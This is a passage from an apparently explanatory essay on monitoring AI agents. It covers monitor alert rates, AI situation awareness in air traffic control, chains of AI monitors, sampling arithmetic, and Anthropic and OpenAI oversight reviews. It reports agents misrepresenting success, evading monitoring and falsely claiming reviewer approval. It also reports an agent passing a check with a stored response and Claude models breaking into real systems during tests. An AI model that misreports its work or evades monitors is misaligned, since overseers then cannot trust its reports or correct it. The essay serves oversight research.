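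These scores overstate the monitors' ability in one respect, because their instructions stated that each SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes and each FeedbackTrace session contained one important choice. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which three monitors had to separate 50 cases that deserved an alert from 50 that did not. The results on the real coding sessions, with sorted evidence, were as follows.

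| Monitor | Alerts when there was something to report | Alerts when there was nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna caught nearly all the choices users should hear about, but it did so by raising an alert in nearly every session. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but it could still raise more alerts than an operator could handle. Suppose that 50 sessions in every 1,000 contain a choice the user should hear about. GLM-5.3 would find 0.54 × 50 = 27 of them and raise 0.16 × 950 = 152 false alarms, so about 15% of its alerts would be worth reading. Luna would find 47 and raise 798 false alarms. People who approve requests without looking would probably start dismissing these alerts too.

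Sun and colleagues examined where the same three monitors went wrong in each failure. Sometimes the monitor had not opened the right file, or had opened it but not displayed the relevant part. But in 69% to 81% of the SpecGAP and SilentSwap failures, and in all the FeedbackTrace failures, the monitor had seen the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion. In Endsley's terms, most of these were failures of comprehension. The people who missed silent defects mostly failed earlier, because they never produced the evidence. It might therefore help to have the monitor collect evidence and a person who knows the purpose of the work interpret it, although nobody has compared monitors and people on the same cases.

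The researchers also built the tool into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had Codex review its own work on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, a program had to show that it could reach an outside service, but it passed its checks by reusing a stored response. Codex reported the check as passed without the review, but wrote that the live connection remained unverified when it used the review. In three of the other tasks, Codex failed to point out the problem without the review, and in the fifth it explained its assumption only after acting on it. Codex did each task once in each condition, so these runs show how such a review can work but not how often it would. The eight models in the main test did not include the strongest current ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

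### Artificial situation awareness in air traffic control

A monitor of this kind looks for problems in another machine's work. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes a more ambitious role for AI in safety-critical work, as an adviser that tracks the situation, the person it advises and its own reliability. Hildebrandt calls this artificial situation awareness and defines it as a set of ten engineering requirements, without claiming that the machine experiences anything. The requirements draw on Endsley's levels, the distributed theory and research on transparency.

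| Requirement | What the system has to do | How far the design meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time perception | Keep a current record of traffic and weather | Possible in principle |
| Structured comprehension | Combine the data using expert rules | Possible in principle |
| Projection | Forecast conflicts between aircraft | Possible in principle |
| Temporal depth | Keep a history covering seconds to weeks | Possible in principle |
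| Transparency | Let people inspect its internal state | Readily met |
| Auditability | Record how it reached each output | Readily met |
| Coherence between agents | Detect and settle disagreements among its AI agents | Partly met |
| Operator modelling | Estimate the controller's workload, attention and awareness | Uncertain outside a simulator |
| Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, recommend or act | Depends on self-monitoring |
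| Self-monitoring | Detect when its own assessments are unreliable | The hardest; still a research problem |

Hildebrandt illustrates the design with a simulated aircraft, A, that turns left of its course because of the weather.

1. A surveillance program detects the turn and starts an assessment. Another agent, which forecasts continuously, has already put aircraft A and B on a watch list because their paths are converging.
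2. A conflict detector looks up the required separation, five nautical miles, in a database of rules that only experts can change. A second database, which holds the live traffic picture and past decisions, shows that descents resolved similar cases in this sector.
3. A supervisor agent compares the other agents' assessments and checks whether their confidence fits the evidence. If one predicts a conflict in four minutes and another predicts that the conflict will resolve itself, the supervisor has them assess the situation again.
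4. A component called the activation governor chooses the response. With four to five minutes left, fairly high confidence and a controller under moderate workload, it issues an urgent recommendation with options.
5. The controller decides. The system can read data but cannot send commands to operational systems, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

Settling the agents' disagreements before the controller sees them gives the controller less to monitor, but it can also remove a useful warning. A controller who receives one reconciled forecast should at least be able to see that the agents initially disagreed.

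Self-monitoring is hard because a system can learn how far to trust its own confidence only by comparing its past assessments with what turned out to be true. The right answers are available in a simulator but often not in live operations. The system would also have to recognise situations outside its competence. Passing messages among several agents also takes time, so Hildebrandt suggests switching to quicker, less thorough methods when a conflict is close. None of this has been tested with controllers. Hildebrandt calls the requirements proposed and unvalidated, and plans a prototype to measure how they affect people's awareness and decisions.

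### When one AI has to watch another

One objection to AI monitors is that operators who cannot tell whether an AI agent's work is sound may be no better at telling whether a monitor's report is sound. Adding a second monitor to check the first raises the same question. AgentMonBench contains a small example of this problem. Two language models graded many of the monitors' answers, and their scores differed by about 0.1 on average on two of the six measures they graded. The question also arises for Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude models.

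False reports do occur in such chains. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

A second AI monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 20% of problems and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Hildebrandt argues that agents built on the same underlying model probably share systematic errors, so safety-critical systems may need different models. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) also lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together. The argument is plausible, but neither source measured how far monitors' errors overlap,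 which would require comparing the cases each one misses. monika_j and Hobbhahn report that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so many companies could not currently rely on their monitors to make different mistakes.

The monitor may also have an easier job than the agent it watches, but the evidence supports this mainly when the job is narrow. Anthropic's automated check, which had to decide only whether a command was acceptable, blocked most of the planted dangerous commands. Monitors did far less well on AgentMonBench, where they had the much broader task of identifying which choice the user would want to confirm. A designer can therefore get better results from a monitor by giving it specific questions, but it will then miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

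The best-supported reply is that the chain can end in evidence that does not depend on any AI's account. Zhu and Cai call an agent's autonomy verifiable only when people can use such evidence to check its success, its compliance with rules and its important side effects. If an agent claims that a reviewer approved its work, for example, the reviewer's own record can show whether that is true. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a good deal of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. But Rein warns that this depends on agents being unable to tamper with the evidence, and wants developers to protect the systems that record and display it as strictly as other critical security systems. Even a perfect log has to be interpreted, and the monitors in AgentMonBench often failed to do this.

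People can also review a random sample of the work themselves. The case for this rests mainly on arithmetic, since experiments on sampling as a check on AI monitors are hard to find. If 2% of sessions contain a serious false report, the chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

In the earlier experiment, people repaired 39% of silent defects. A reviewer who recognised only that share of such cases would need to review about 380 sessions for the same chance of finding one. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, even a perfect reviewer would need about 30,000. Sampling can therefore measure common faults but gives little reassurance about rare disasters. The sample should include sessions that the monitor cleared, because reviewing only its alerts would reveal its false alarms but not its misses.

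### Who has to know what in an organisation

A company that runs thousands of AI agents cannot send every alert to everyone. The developer in charge of an agent needs to know which of its choices to check. The team that runs the monitors needs to know which agents the monitors do not cover. Whoever can halt the work needs to hear of a serious alert within minutes. The executives who decide whether to train or release a model need to know how much the monitors are likely to miss.

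Anthropic had a gap of this kind in 2026. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. Anthropic was also mistaken about how its own tests were set up.

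Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the search found three of the incidents. It missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. Staff came across that set while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization that had requested it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, but four cases are a small test, and the conclusion that there were no others as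 serious still relies on Claude's reading of Claude's transcripts.

Once a person learns of a problem, the organisation has to be able to act on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves between these stages. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the output stops, in line with Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown.

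The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. In an earlier OpenAI incident that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Control Room should help a great deal if most of that time went on finding and stopping the job, but it would make little difference if the time went on working out what the alert meant or who had the authority to act. Monitoring also takes computing power that a company could use for other work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

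Senior managers have to decide about a whole model and cannot review single alerts, so they need a different kind of picture. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

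Anthropic's *Risk Report* serves a similar purpose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed how convincing it was in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this more on the models' limited abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The public version also gave too favourable a picture of Anthropic's monitoring, because Anthropic had withheld examples that made it look weaker.

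METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. If METR is right, the reassurance weakens as the models become more capable, and Anthropic would then depend more on the monitors.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative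 for the acceleration assessment, saying it could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.
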